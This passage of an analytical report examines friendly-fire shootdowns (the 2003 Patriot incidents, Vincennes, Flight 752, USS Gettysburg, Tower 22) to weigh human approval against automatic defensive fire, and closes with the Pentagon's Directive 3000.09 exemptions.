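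Retired Navy officer Bradley Martin told Ziezulewicz that ships had handled far more engagements in the past year than in the previous 50 years, and mostly correctly. The investigation into how the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a U.S. Navy jet that December was still under way. The officers' accounts are good evidence of strain, but the article includes no measurements of how much fatigue slowed decisions or caused mistakes.

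Crews also change too often. A ship's watch team may train together for months, and then lose some of its members to new assignments before the ship deploys. The former destroyer commander said it would be "a miracle" to keep the same team from basic training through deployment.

The Army has had the same difficulty with Patriot. Hawley writes in Armed Forces Journal that soldiers need several years of full-time work to develop enough expertise, but normal rotation moves them to other jobs before then. Crews arriving at an advanced training facility often needed remedial lessons before they could use it. After an operational test, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, Michael Gilmore, concluded that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

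Training determines whether an operator's approval or veto is worth having. In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew with a highly automated system amounts to a fully automatic system, because the crew doesn't know enough to overrule it. The Army's inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns criticized Patriot training for teaching rote drills instead of critical thinking. A crew trained this way may approve shots quickly without checking much, which would make its capacity look high in the table.

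Hawley's team and the Army's air defense school later ran a demonstration course for soldiers from a Patriot unit, with expert instructors and repeated practice on specific skills. Hawley reports positive results but gives no figures. Units then gained access to more training equipment, but the Army did little to change how it taught people to use that equipment.

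## The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003

Two Patriot shootdowns early in the invasion of Iraq led the Army to re-examine its training. Before dawn on March 23, 2003, a U.S. battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both of its crew. Soon after midnight on April 2, Patriot crews supporting the advance on Baghdad shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

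Patriot's job in that war was to stop ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Crews could also fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. In both shootdowns, the crews thought they were firing at a missile.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the official inquiry, which drew on the jet's data recorder and British and American witnesses.

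The battery's crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The object was a friendly jet that had just started its descent and was at about 18,000 feet (5.5 kilometers). The computer classified it as a missile because its flight path met the criteria for one. The battery sent an IFF query, got no reply, and fired.

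The crew had little other information. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had no data link and could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. Coalition aircraft used two IFF codes, the encrypted Mode 4 and the simpler Mode 1. The crew could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes.

The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. Ground staff had checked it before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. A power failure could also have stopped Mode 1 replies, so loading those codes might not have saved the jet.

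The lack of a reply was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because Patriot already used it as one of the criteria for classifying an object as a hostile missile. A crew that treated the missile symbol and the missing reply as separate evidence would have counted the same fact twice.

The other criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, adds that the crew could have entered narrower criteria by hand if headquarters had radioed them.

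The British summary doesn't specify the firing mode, but it describes the crew deciding to engage and launching the interceptor, which suggests operator-approved firing. However, Hawley writes that commanders afterward sought a way to get a second look while the system "could remain in automatic engagement mode", which suggests that at least some batteries were already using it. In either mode, the crew could have prevented the shot if it had doubted the computer's label.

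### One minute or ten seconds

The British inquiry, which examined the Tornado engagement in detail, found that the Patriot crew had "about one minute" to decide. Another common figure is less than ten seconds. It appears in Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), in an explanation of how little time crews have against ballistic missiles. Hawley doesn't say how he arrived at it, and the computer had not classified the Tornado as a ballistic missile.

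One minute is the better-supported figure for the time available. Both figures could be right if the crew had a minute but fired within ten seconds. That would fit its training, since the Ministry of Defence notes that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

A minute is at least three times as long as the *Carney*'s crew needed for an entire engagement in the Red Sea. The inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

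Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, because it appeared to be heading for the crew's own radar. But a crew with a full minute could have watched the track for 30 seconds and still had time to fire once. Firing early leaves time for a second shot, as in the cruise missile example, but here it also meant firing before the mistake would probably have become obvious.

U.S. investigators found that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). They found no negligence and disciplined nobody.

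### "Bring your launchers to ready"

By April 2, launchers were on standby so that commanders could review a target before firing, but the batteries were still in automatic mode. An order to end the standby caused the second shootdown.

White and another F/A-18 pilot were flying back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* when a Patriot battery reported a ballistic missile to its battalion command post. The command post also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front reported a missile too and concluded that it was itself the target. According to a U.S. Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), these matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

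The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command post, then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only the standby setting was keeping them from firing. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired without another order. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have readied the launchers without firing them.

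Central Command's wording supports this account. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command post "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", and two interceptors launched. Investigators also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but the public summary doesn't explain how.

There is no official figure for how many seconds the crew had. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation, gives the most detailed public account of what the crew saw. Riggs had been embedded with the battery but left before the shootdown, so he relied on unnamed sources for the events of that night. They told him the display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the battery's own position. An operator could have opened another page to check whether the object was moving as fast as a missile, but the interceptors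 launched before anyone did.

Riggs's details should be read with some caution. He reports that the Tornado appeared on the display as a cruise missile, which contradicts the British inquiry. None of the battalion's data recorders was working on April 2, so investigators couldn't replay what the operators had seen.

Accounts also differ on what the track was. Central Command's summary describes operators mistaking the jet for a missile. Hawley writes that radar interference created a false missile track. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that has to hit its target directly. As it neared the predicted position, its own radar searched for the supposed missile and found White's jet instead.

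Checking the track's speed would probably have exposed the mistake if the track was following the jet. But if interference had created a track that moved like a missile, the check might have made the crew more confident that it was one. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), suspected that Patriot radars close to each other had picked up one another's signals. This hypothesis could explain why more than one battery reported a missile.

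An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't aborted the interceptors in flight. White's father told reporters that the interceptors destroyed the jet less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. The director would have had to recognize the mistake and get an abort order to the battery in that time. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and thought the board was judging with hindsight. Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action.

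### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

During the 30 days of fighting that the Defense Science Board studied, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, and Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Because there were so many more aircraft than missiles, even a very rare error in identifying aircraft could produce a large share of the alarms.

Let $p$ be the chance that Patriot mistakes one sortie for a missile, and suppose that it correctly recognizes all nine real missiles. The share of missile alarms caused by friendly aircraft is then

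$$\frac{41{,}000\,p}{41{,}000\,p + 9}$$

| Sorties mistaken for missiles | False alarms | Share of alarms that are friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 41,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in about 4,600 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |

Even if Patriot misread just one sortie in 4,600 as a missile, a crew that saw a missile symbol would have only an even chance of facing a real missile. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports six more missiles that Patriot recognized but crews didn't shoot at because of where they were going to land. Including these brings the total to 15 real missiles, and the chance is then even at one error in about 2,700 sorties.

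One sortie can also give Patriot many chances to make a mistake. About 60 batteries were operating, and the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If there were two million, an error in one of every 220,000 would produce about nine false alarms. Testers could easily miss such a rare error before a war.

The same software would cause far less trouble in the kind of war that best suits Patriot's automatic mode. With 900 enemy missiles and 4,100 friendly sorties, an error rate of one in 4,600 sorties would produce about one false alarm for every thousand enemy missiles.

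In the actual war, U.S. batteries fired on 11 targets, two of which (18 percent) were friendly aircraft. That percentage matches the second row of the table, but it is a share of shots rather than alarms. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 200 alongside the nine real missiles, only about 4 percent of the alarms were real, and crews must have rejected nearly all the false ones.

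*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) gives a higher figure of 25 percent, or three friendly fire incidents in 12 engagements. In the third incident, a U.S. F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to his jet, damaging the radar but hurting nobody. Since Patriot didn't fire in that incident, 18 percent is the better measure of its mistaken shots.

### Competing explanations

The IFF failure best explains the Tornado shootdown. The British inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the aircraft's classification as a missile and the shot. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, aircraft in earlier exercises received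 so many queries that their transponders overloaded.

Better IFF might not have saved White, because if Hawley is right that the track was false, no aircraft was at its position to answer a query.

Isolation is also only a partial explanation. The Tornado battery might have held its fire if it had seen the wider air picture. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the other Tornado's IFF was working, so a connected crew could have known that a pair was returning. The crews involved in the F/A-18 shootdown were connected, but the connection spread the mistake because each report seemed to confirm the others. A report from a different kind of sensor, such as a radar aircraft, would have been a better check than one from another Patriot with the same weaknesses.

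Limited training and trust in the software contributed to both shootdowns. According to Hawley, the Army's inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training. The Army briefing found that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened crews' ability to track aircraft. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had trained against generic threats and had little practice in spotting false alarms.

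Two other incidents suggest that crews could quickly learn to doubt the system. According to Riggs's sources, the symbol for the second F/A-18 also changed to a missile on the display of a battery about 100 miles farther south. Its officers had orders to launch but examined the flight data first and held their fire. The next day, the crew of the battery that had shot down White saw 15 missile tracks at once. They had lost contact with the command post and were allowed to shoot, but they did not fire because they no longer trusted the display.

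The Army could have warned its crews about false missile tracks earlier. A battery in Jordan had seen them before the invasion, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs was in a command post in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" at soldiers who were looking at a missile symbol. They told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

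Ding traces the shootdowns to how the Pentagon bought software years earlier. Raytheon developed Patriot's upgrades in a fixed sequence and collected most of the soldiers' feedback only when the design was nearly finished. Hawley makes the same criticism, but also calls the shootdowns "normal accidents", a term for failures that are bound to happen in very complex systems. Ding rejects that explanation because the weaknesses were known and could have been fixed. Operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks, which supports his view. But the Army didn't need new software to load the Mode 1 codes, narrow the missile criteria or share the warning from Jordan. Air planners could also have taken the batteries into account when they set the Tornado's route home.

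### How short of time the crews were

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was under pressure largely because the computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile. Crews normally wait for higher headquarters to order a shot at an aircraft, but that classification let this crew fire on its own under self-defense rules. McCarthy thinks the radio relay was too slow for the crew to check with headquarters in time. With a working data link and narrower classification criteria, the crew would probably have had enough time to identify the same jet on the same path.

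A crew defending only against missiles can be cautious about firing on anything that might be an aircraft, but this is harder when the enemy is also sending aircraft. When Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three U.S. F-15Es in March 2026, Iran was attacking with aircraft as well as missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026).

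The Patriot crews in the F/A-18 shootdown had better reason to think that time was short, because the display apparently showed a ballistic missile about to hit one of their batteries. The battery farther south had more time to check, since an object at three times the speed of sound takes about two and a half minutes to cover 100 miles. Even near the front, there may have been a few seconds to look at the track's speed, but in automatic mode Patriot fired as soon as a launcher was ready.

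### The price of taking away Patriot's authority

The official recommendations followed from the different explanations of the shootdowns. The Defense Science Board wanted a working Mode 4 IFF system, better sharing of tracks between Patriot and other systems, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and more operator control over firing. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended a radio check of every aircraft's IFF after takeoff and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Army briefing advised crews to operate Patriot manually and commanders to avoid leaving batteries isolated.

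The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications and had them practice on cases like those of 2003. It also tested a larger battalion command post, the Fire Coordination Center, modeled on a warship's combat center, because it no longer thought two people in a van could handle engagements. But Hawley reports that mistaken shots at friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" in the test, which also used new software. He thought the unit had trained too little for the test to be a good measure of what the command post could do with a well-prepared crew.

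The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, imposed the most drastic remedy right after White's death. It barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defense, without specific permission for each engagement.

In the earlier ballistic missile example, a Patriot crew without a cue from another sensor has 15 seconds, and a call for permission would take 30. With a cue, the crew would have 42 seconds left after the call. Hawley concludes that the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. Patriot didn't fire again during the invasion, and by luck there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at.

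The rule therefore caused no deaths, but it could have. Before it took effect, Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. In 1991, a single Scud that Patriot failed to intercept hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Air Force controllers knew much more about friendly flights than an isolated battery's crew did, so if the Air Force had imposed the rule at the start of the 2003 war, the three airmen might well have survived, but some of the nine missiles might have gotten through.

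A narrower rule could have required permission to fire at everything except ballistic missiles. This might have protected the Tornado without weakening missile defense much, but it wouldn't have protected White, because the system had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force and that the Air Force kept authority over any Patriot shot.

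## Wrong decisions by people who had the last word

Requiring permission for every shot, as the Air Force did with Patriot, protects friendly aircraft only if the person giving permission has better information than the system or reads its data more carefully. In 1988, 2020 and 2024, people approved shots at two airliners and two U.S. Navy jets. In January 2024, a crew in Jordan made the opposite mistake by doing nothing for four minutes while an attack drone flew toward its base.

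### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was firing at Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Rear Admiral William Fogarty, 1988) reconstructed the engagement from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

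| Approximate time before the order to fire | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | The ship's radar detects the airliner 87 km away, just after takeoff. |
| 5 minutes | The crew radios its first warning. |
| 4 minutes | An operator reports a military IFF code that Iranian F-14 fighters use. |
| 3 minutes | With the aircraft 52 km away, the ship announces that it will fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turns away. The task force commander agrees but wants a warning first. |
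| 1½ minutes | The aircraft reaches 37 km. The captain, William Rogers, decides to wait. |
| 20–30 seconds | Crew members start reporting that the aircraft is descending. |
| 0 | Rogers turns the firing key. |

The missiles launched 17 seconds later and hit 21 seconds after that. The tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily the whole time and sent only its civilian IFF code.

The military code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried its signal much farther than normal. The operator had set his IFF equipment to accept replies from the area around the airport, and he kept that setting for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew toward the ship.

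Explanations for the false reports of a descent differ. Fogarty's team thought that stress might have led an operator already convinced he was watching an F-14 to distort what he saw. He might also have read out the shrinking distance, which others took for altitude. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, blames a reused track number. *Vincennes* first numbered the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that the frigate USS *Sides* had given it. The old number went to a U.S. Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, so when Rogers asked about 4474, he got a correct answer about that jet instead of the airliner.

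Fogarty concluded that the data link hadn't mixed up the two tracks, but people could still have used the old number. His timeline gives Cox some support. A minute or two before the shot, an operator briefly called up track 4474, which was moving at 448 knots. *Vincennes* later reported that its target was flying at 445 knots, though the airliner's real speed was about 385.

Rogers had known about the aircraft for 3 minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, estimated that he effectively had less than a minute to decide. Rogers spent most of the time on the gunboats, and the large screen in front of him couldn't display altitude. The officer he relied on for air defense had the altitude on a console in front of him. Crist concluded that one look at it would have shown that the aircraft was climbing.

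The crew missed other chances to catch the mistake. One officer told Rogers that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged the remark. According to Cox, a sailor checked the flight schedule but didn't find Flight 655, partly because the room was dark, the airports were in different time zones and the flight had left 27 minutes late.

The reviewers disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data, and Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the outcome. Local orders labeled every track from Iran as an assumed enemy, so without the F-14 report Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that didn't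 answer warnings. But the captain of *Sides*, David Carlson, saw that the aircraft was climbing and sending out no fighter radar signals, and concluded it was an airliner. He didn't tell *Vincennes*, because he assumed an Aegis ship had better information than he did.

Rogers was partly responsible for the shortage of time. According to Cox, Rogers took the ship toward the strait twice that morning, the second time after a superior had countermanded the first move, and followed the gunboats into Iranian waters. If the ship had been farther from the airport, the crew could have watched the airliner climb for longer before it came close.

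### Flight 752 over Tehran

On January 8, 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that U.S. forces were using. Iran expected a counterattack and put its air defenses on high alert, but left the airspace over Tehran open. About four hours later, a Revolutionary Guard unit with a Tor-M1, a mobile air defense missile system, shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after takeoff, killing all 176 people aboard.

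The Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) gives the times, which are accurate to about three seconds.

| Time after detection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The operator detects the aircraft. |
| 25 seconds | He tries to report it to the coordination center, but the message doesn't get through. |
| 45 seconds | He fires a missile. |
| 63 seconds | The missile's fuse goes off near the aircraft. |
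| 75 seconds | He fires a second missile. |
| 4 minutes 27 seconds | The aircraft crashes. |

The operator therefore waited 20 seconds for an answer. Under his procedures, he wasn't allowed to fire without one.

His radar also showed the wrong direction because the crew had failed to realign the system with north after the unit moved, which rotated everything on the display by 107 degrees. The airliner was coming from the airport to the southeast, but the display showed it coming from the southwest, roughly the direction of Iraq. Its altitude and course were normal, and its transponder was working.

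The operator had more time than he used. His second launch suggests that the aircraft was still in range 30 seconds after the first launch. According to experts cited in *Other Claims*, a section of the Canadian government's report on the case, he could probably also have stopped a missile in flight by cutting off its radar guidance. The first missile flew for 18 seconds, so he would have had less than that to stop it.

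That report, Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), agrees that the radar was probably misaligned. The Canadian team knows of no evidence against Iran's claim that the operator fired without approval, but it rejects the idea that he alone was to blame. Nine other flights had left the airport that day. Four of them left after the time Iran gives for the unit's move, so they would also have appeared to come from the wrong direction. If the operator asked his command about them, as the procedures required, his superiors had several chances to notice the error. Iran says the unit was on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off, which would have left far fewer chances, but the team thinks standby was unlikely at such a high level of alert.

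If the message had gone through, it might have saved the aircraft. Janes (2020) points out that the coordination center had cleared the flight and might have realized that the radar was misaligned. Iran hasn't fully explained the failure, and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) criticizes Iran's final report for not discussing how commanders supervised units in the field. The timeline depends largely on Iran's own account because only Iran has full access to the witnesses and records.

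### USS *Gettysburg*

Shortly before midnight UTC on December 21, 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile hit its target after both crew members had ejected, and they survived. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire at it, according to Marine Corps Times' summary of the Navy's investigation.

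Hours earlier, *Truman*'s aircraft had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and missiles sooner than expected. Link 16, the data link through which ships and jets share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening. *Gettysburg*'s IFF equipment was also failing. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift took over while the jets were returning and didn't know about the fault. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

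TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. *Gettysburg* misidentified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile, and the captain, Justin Hodges, decided to shoot.

Neither account gives the time he had to decide. The ship in the earlier sea-skimming example has 70 seconds to decide about a subsonic missile. A jet coming in to land normally flies high enough for a ship to track it for much longer, but the reduced radar coverage may have shortened that time.

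*Gettysburg* fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., and somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. TWZ also mentions calls to cease fire that people ignored or didn't hear. An order would have had to reach the ship within about a minute to save the second jet, so its survival depended more on a lucky near miss than on anything the commanders did.

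The Navy found that Hodges's decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent", and he lost his command. In 1988, Fogarty had found that Rogers "acted in a prudent manner". Both captains had relied on false information from their crews, but Fogarty judged Rogers by what his crew had told him, while the later investigators judged Hodges by "the totality of information available", which included the faults in his own equipment. By that standard, Rogers would have been judged more harshly, because consoles a few steps away from him showed that the airliner was climbing.

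U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" (sailors speaking up firmly) as causes. *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. Vice Admiral Wikoff, who had said he would never question a captain for firing at a diving ballistic missile, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up.

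### Four minutes at Tower 22

On January 28, 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three soldiers and injured more than 70 people at Tower 22, a small U.S. base in Jordan near the borders with Syria and Iraq. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the Army's investigation, but the Army had withheld more than half of it.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| Just after 4:00 a.m. | The base receives a report that militias are discussing a drone attack online. The second-in-command tells the watch crew to "stay vigilant". |
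| 5:30 | The crew watches a U.S. drone finish its flight. |
| 5:31 | The radar display shows an unknown object approaching from the south. The crew and its best camera stay on the U.S. drone as it lands. |
| 5:35 | The attack drone hits the living quarters. |

The crew couldn't have shot the drone down, because the base had only electronic equipment for disabling drones or throwing them off course. Four months earlier, the Army's regional headquarters had turned down the base's request for a system that could shoot them down, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training. Headquarters had also refused the base a better radar.

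The crew could have tried to jam the drone and, more importantly, told people to take cover. Four minutes is a long time for that, and the soldiers would have lost only some sleep if the alarm had been false. Crew members told investigators that they had seen two objects, which they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter. Pointing the camera at the unknown object might have shown within seconds what it was.

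The crew was tired from 12-hour night shifts, which the Army later cut to eight hours. An enlisted soldier was in charge instead of an officer, and crew members "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". Investigators thought the attackers might have timed the strike for when the friendly drone was landing.

### Whether human approval prevents such mistakes

| Case | Time available | Time used | What might have changed the decision |
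|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | About 7 minutes for the crew, under 4 for the captain | Nearly all of it | The aircraft was climbing. |
| Flight 752 | At least 75 seconds | 45 seconds | It had just taken off from Tehran's airport. |
| *Gettysburg* | Not published | Not published | The ship's IFF wasn't working, and some jets hadn't landed. |
| Tower 22 | 4 minutes | All of it, without acting | The object was neither a bird nor the friendly drone. |

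In the first three cases a person had to approve the shot and did, so human approval doesn't prevent all mistakes of this kind. There was sometimes enough time to check. Someone aboard *Vincennes* only had to look at a number, and the crew at Tower 22 only had to turn a camera.

Approval still prevents some mistakes. Carlson identified the airliner correctly from a less capable ship. Rogers had announced that he would fire at 37 kilometers but waited more than a minute after the aircraft reached that range. Somebody on *Gettysburg* didn't fire at the third jet. The cases in this section are also a biased sample, because the military investigates mistaken shots much more thoroughly than the occasions when a crew looked again and held its fire. The day before the *Vincennes* incident, for example, the cruiser USS *Halsey* radioed warnings to two Iranian aircraft, which then turned away.

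Fighter pilots may also make wrong decisions, even though they always have the last word on a shot and can sometimes see the target. According to preliminary accounts, fighter aircraft were responsible for the loss of the three F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 and for a shootdown near the Strait of Hormuz that year, though later findings could change that.

### Whether automatic firing would have avoided them

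The case for automation is strongest for *Vincennes*, because the crew's reports contradicted the computer's data, which were correct. The automatic firing rule used earlier as an illustration covers only tracks faster than 200 meters per second and below 1,000 meters, so it would not have fired on the airliner, which was almost 4 kilometers up.

But the airliner's speed was 198 meters per second, just under the limit. Suppose the captain had worried about slower missiles that dive from high up, and had lowered the speed limit a little and removed the altitude limit. The computer would have fired at 20 kilometers, close to where Rogers did, because the airliner was flying straight at the ship from the Iranian coast and its civilian code didn't count as a friendly reply. If the computer had followed his announced plan to fire at 37 kilometers, it would have shot the airliner down sooner.

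The one relevant automatic rule in use on *Vincennes* that day labeled unknown tracks as assumed enemies only if they were flying at 1,150 knots or more, about three times the airliner's speed. People had written the much broader order to treat everything from Iran as an assumed enemy. A firing rule that relied on the assumed-enemy label would have repeated their mistake.

In the Tehran case, a computer would have received the same wrong direction as the operator, and it might not have waited 45 seconds. But a different kind of automation, a lock that physically prevented the launcher from firing without a signal from the coordination center, would have saved the aircraft because the operator could not have ignored the procedure. With such a lock, however, an attacker could disable the battery by cutting its communications. Iran was expecting an attack that night, so its commanders might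 not have accepted that risk.

At Tower 22, an automatic alarm could have given everyone up to four minutes to reach a bunker. But the base's radars couldn't tell drones from other objects, so the alarm might also have gone off for birds, and soldiers might have learned to ignore it, as the operator on the *Stark* did when he silenced his alarm. Automatic jamming would have been riskier because a U.S. drone was landing at the time.

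The *Gettysburg* case shows most clearly why the choice between a person and a computer may matter less than the quality of the data. Suppose there are ten friendly aircraft in the air for every enemy missile, and missiles never answer IFF. If $m$ is the share of friendly aircraft whose replies don't register, the chance that a silent track is a missile is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10m}$$

If the identification equipment is working and misses 2 percent of replies, the chance that a silent track is hostile is 83 percent, and firing may look reasonable if little time is left. If the equipment has failed completely, the chance is 9 percent, and the track is far more likely to be a friendly jet. The track looks the same on the display in both cases, so an officer who doesn't know about the failure will approve the shot for the same reason an automatic rule would fire.

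A second check helps only if it uses different information. Suppose a computer mistakes 10 out of 1,000 returning jets for missiles. If the operators have independent evidence and accept 8 percent of the computer's mistakes, as the West Point cadets did in the easier rounds, about one of the ten jets is still in danger. If the operators see only the data the computer used, all ten are in danger. For the same reason, the missing IFF reply was no real check in the 2003 Tornado shootdown.

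Software could do some of this checking. It could detect that no aircraft known to be friendly was answering IFF signals, warn the crew and suspend automatic firing. The Navy found that the IFF problem on *Gettysburg* affected other ships too, and by December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Until such faults are fixed, an officer can get around them only by asking someone with a different source of information. Flight 752 was broadcasting its identity and position, so a civilian air traffic controller could have identified it immediately. *Gettysburg*'s crew could have asked the carrier whether all its jets had landed.

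## Laws and policies on automatic defensive fire

Neither U.S. policy nor the law of armed conflict requires a person to approve each defensive shot. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 even makes it easier to field an automatic weapon for defending a base or a ship than for most other uses.

### What the Pentagon exempts from review

Under the 2023 text, three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the weapon and that it finishes an engagement within the time and area its commander intended.

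According to the Department of Defense, a defensive system can skip this review if it meets all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises it and can stop it.
- It fires at "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people.
- It provides local defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks".
- It protects an installation with personnel, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people aboard.

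The 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive broadened the exemption. The older version covered only static defense of manned installations and onboard defense of manned platforms. The new version allows the weapon to be elsewhere on a network. It also exempts supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles, even if the attack is neither time-critical nor a saturation attack. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

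Judging by the wording alone, the rules would probably apply as follows.

| System | Senior review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode on a crewed warship | Exempt | It defends the ship it is on. |
| Patriot in automatic mode at an air base | Exempt | It defends an installation with personnel. |
| Patriot in automatic mode over a city | Unclear | A city isn't obviously an "installation". |
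| Interceptor drone sent at a target the operator picked | Exempt | It counts as semi-autonomous. |
| Automatic jamming of drones | Exempt | The force is neither lethal nor kinetic. |
| Orbital interceptors that fire automatically | Required | Defending a whole country isn't "local". |

A weapon also counts as semi-autonomous if an operator approves a group of targets, such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft, but a type of aircraft doesn't count as a group. An Aegis ship that fires at any track meeting a doctrine statement is therefore an autonomous weapon under the directive, even though its captain approved the statement.

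Exempt systems still need a legal review, realistic testing, trained operators and displays those operators can understand. The Pentagon must document why each system qualifies, and commanders can't use it outside the exempt conditions without the senior officials' approval. But the directive doesn't define "time-critical" or "saturation". A single propeller-driven Shahed that leaves a crew six minutes to decide hardly seems time-critical. A commander could, however, call 500 of them in a night a saturation attack, even if they arrive 43 seconds apart.

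SecurityWeek reports that Emil Michael, in a podcast where he discussed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, asked who could oppose a laser that autonomously shot down drones while soldiers slept. Such a laser would probably already be exempt if an operator were on watch.

### Pressure to change the directive

The White House's June 2026 *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* set a September 3 deadline for updating the directive and ordered annual reviews. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hasty revision could endanger U.S. and allied troops. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgment.

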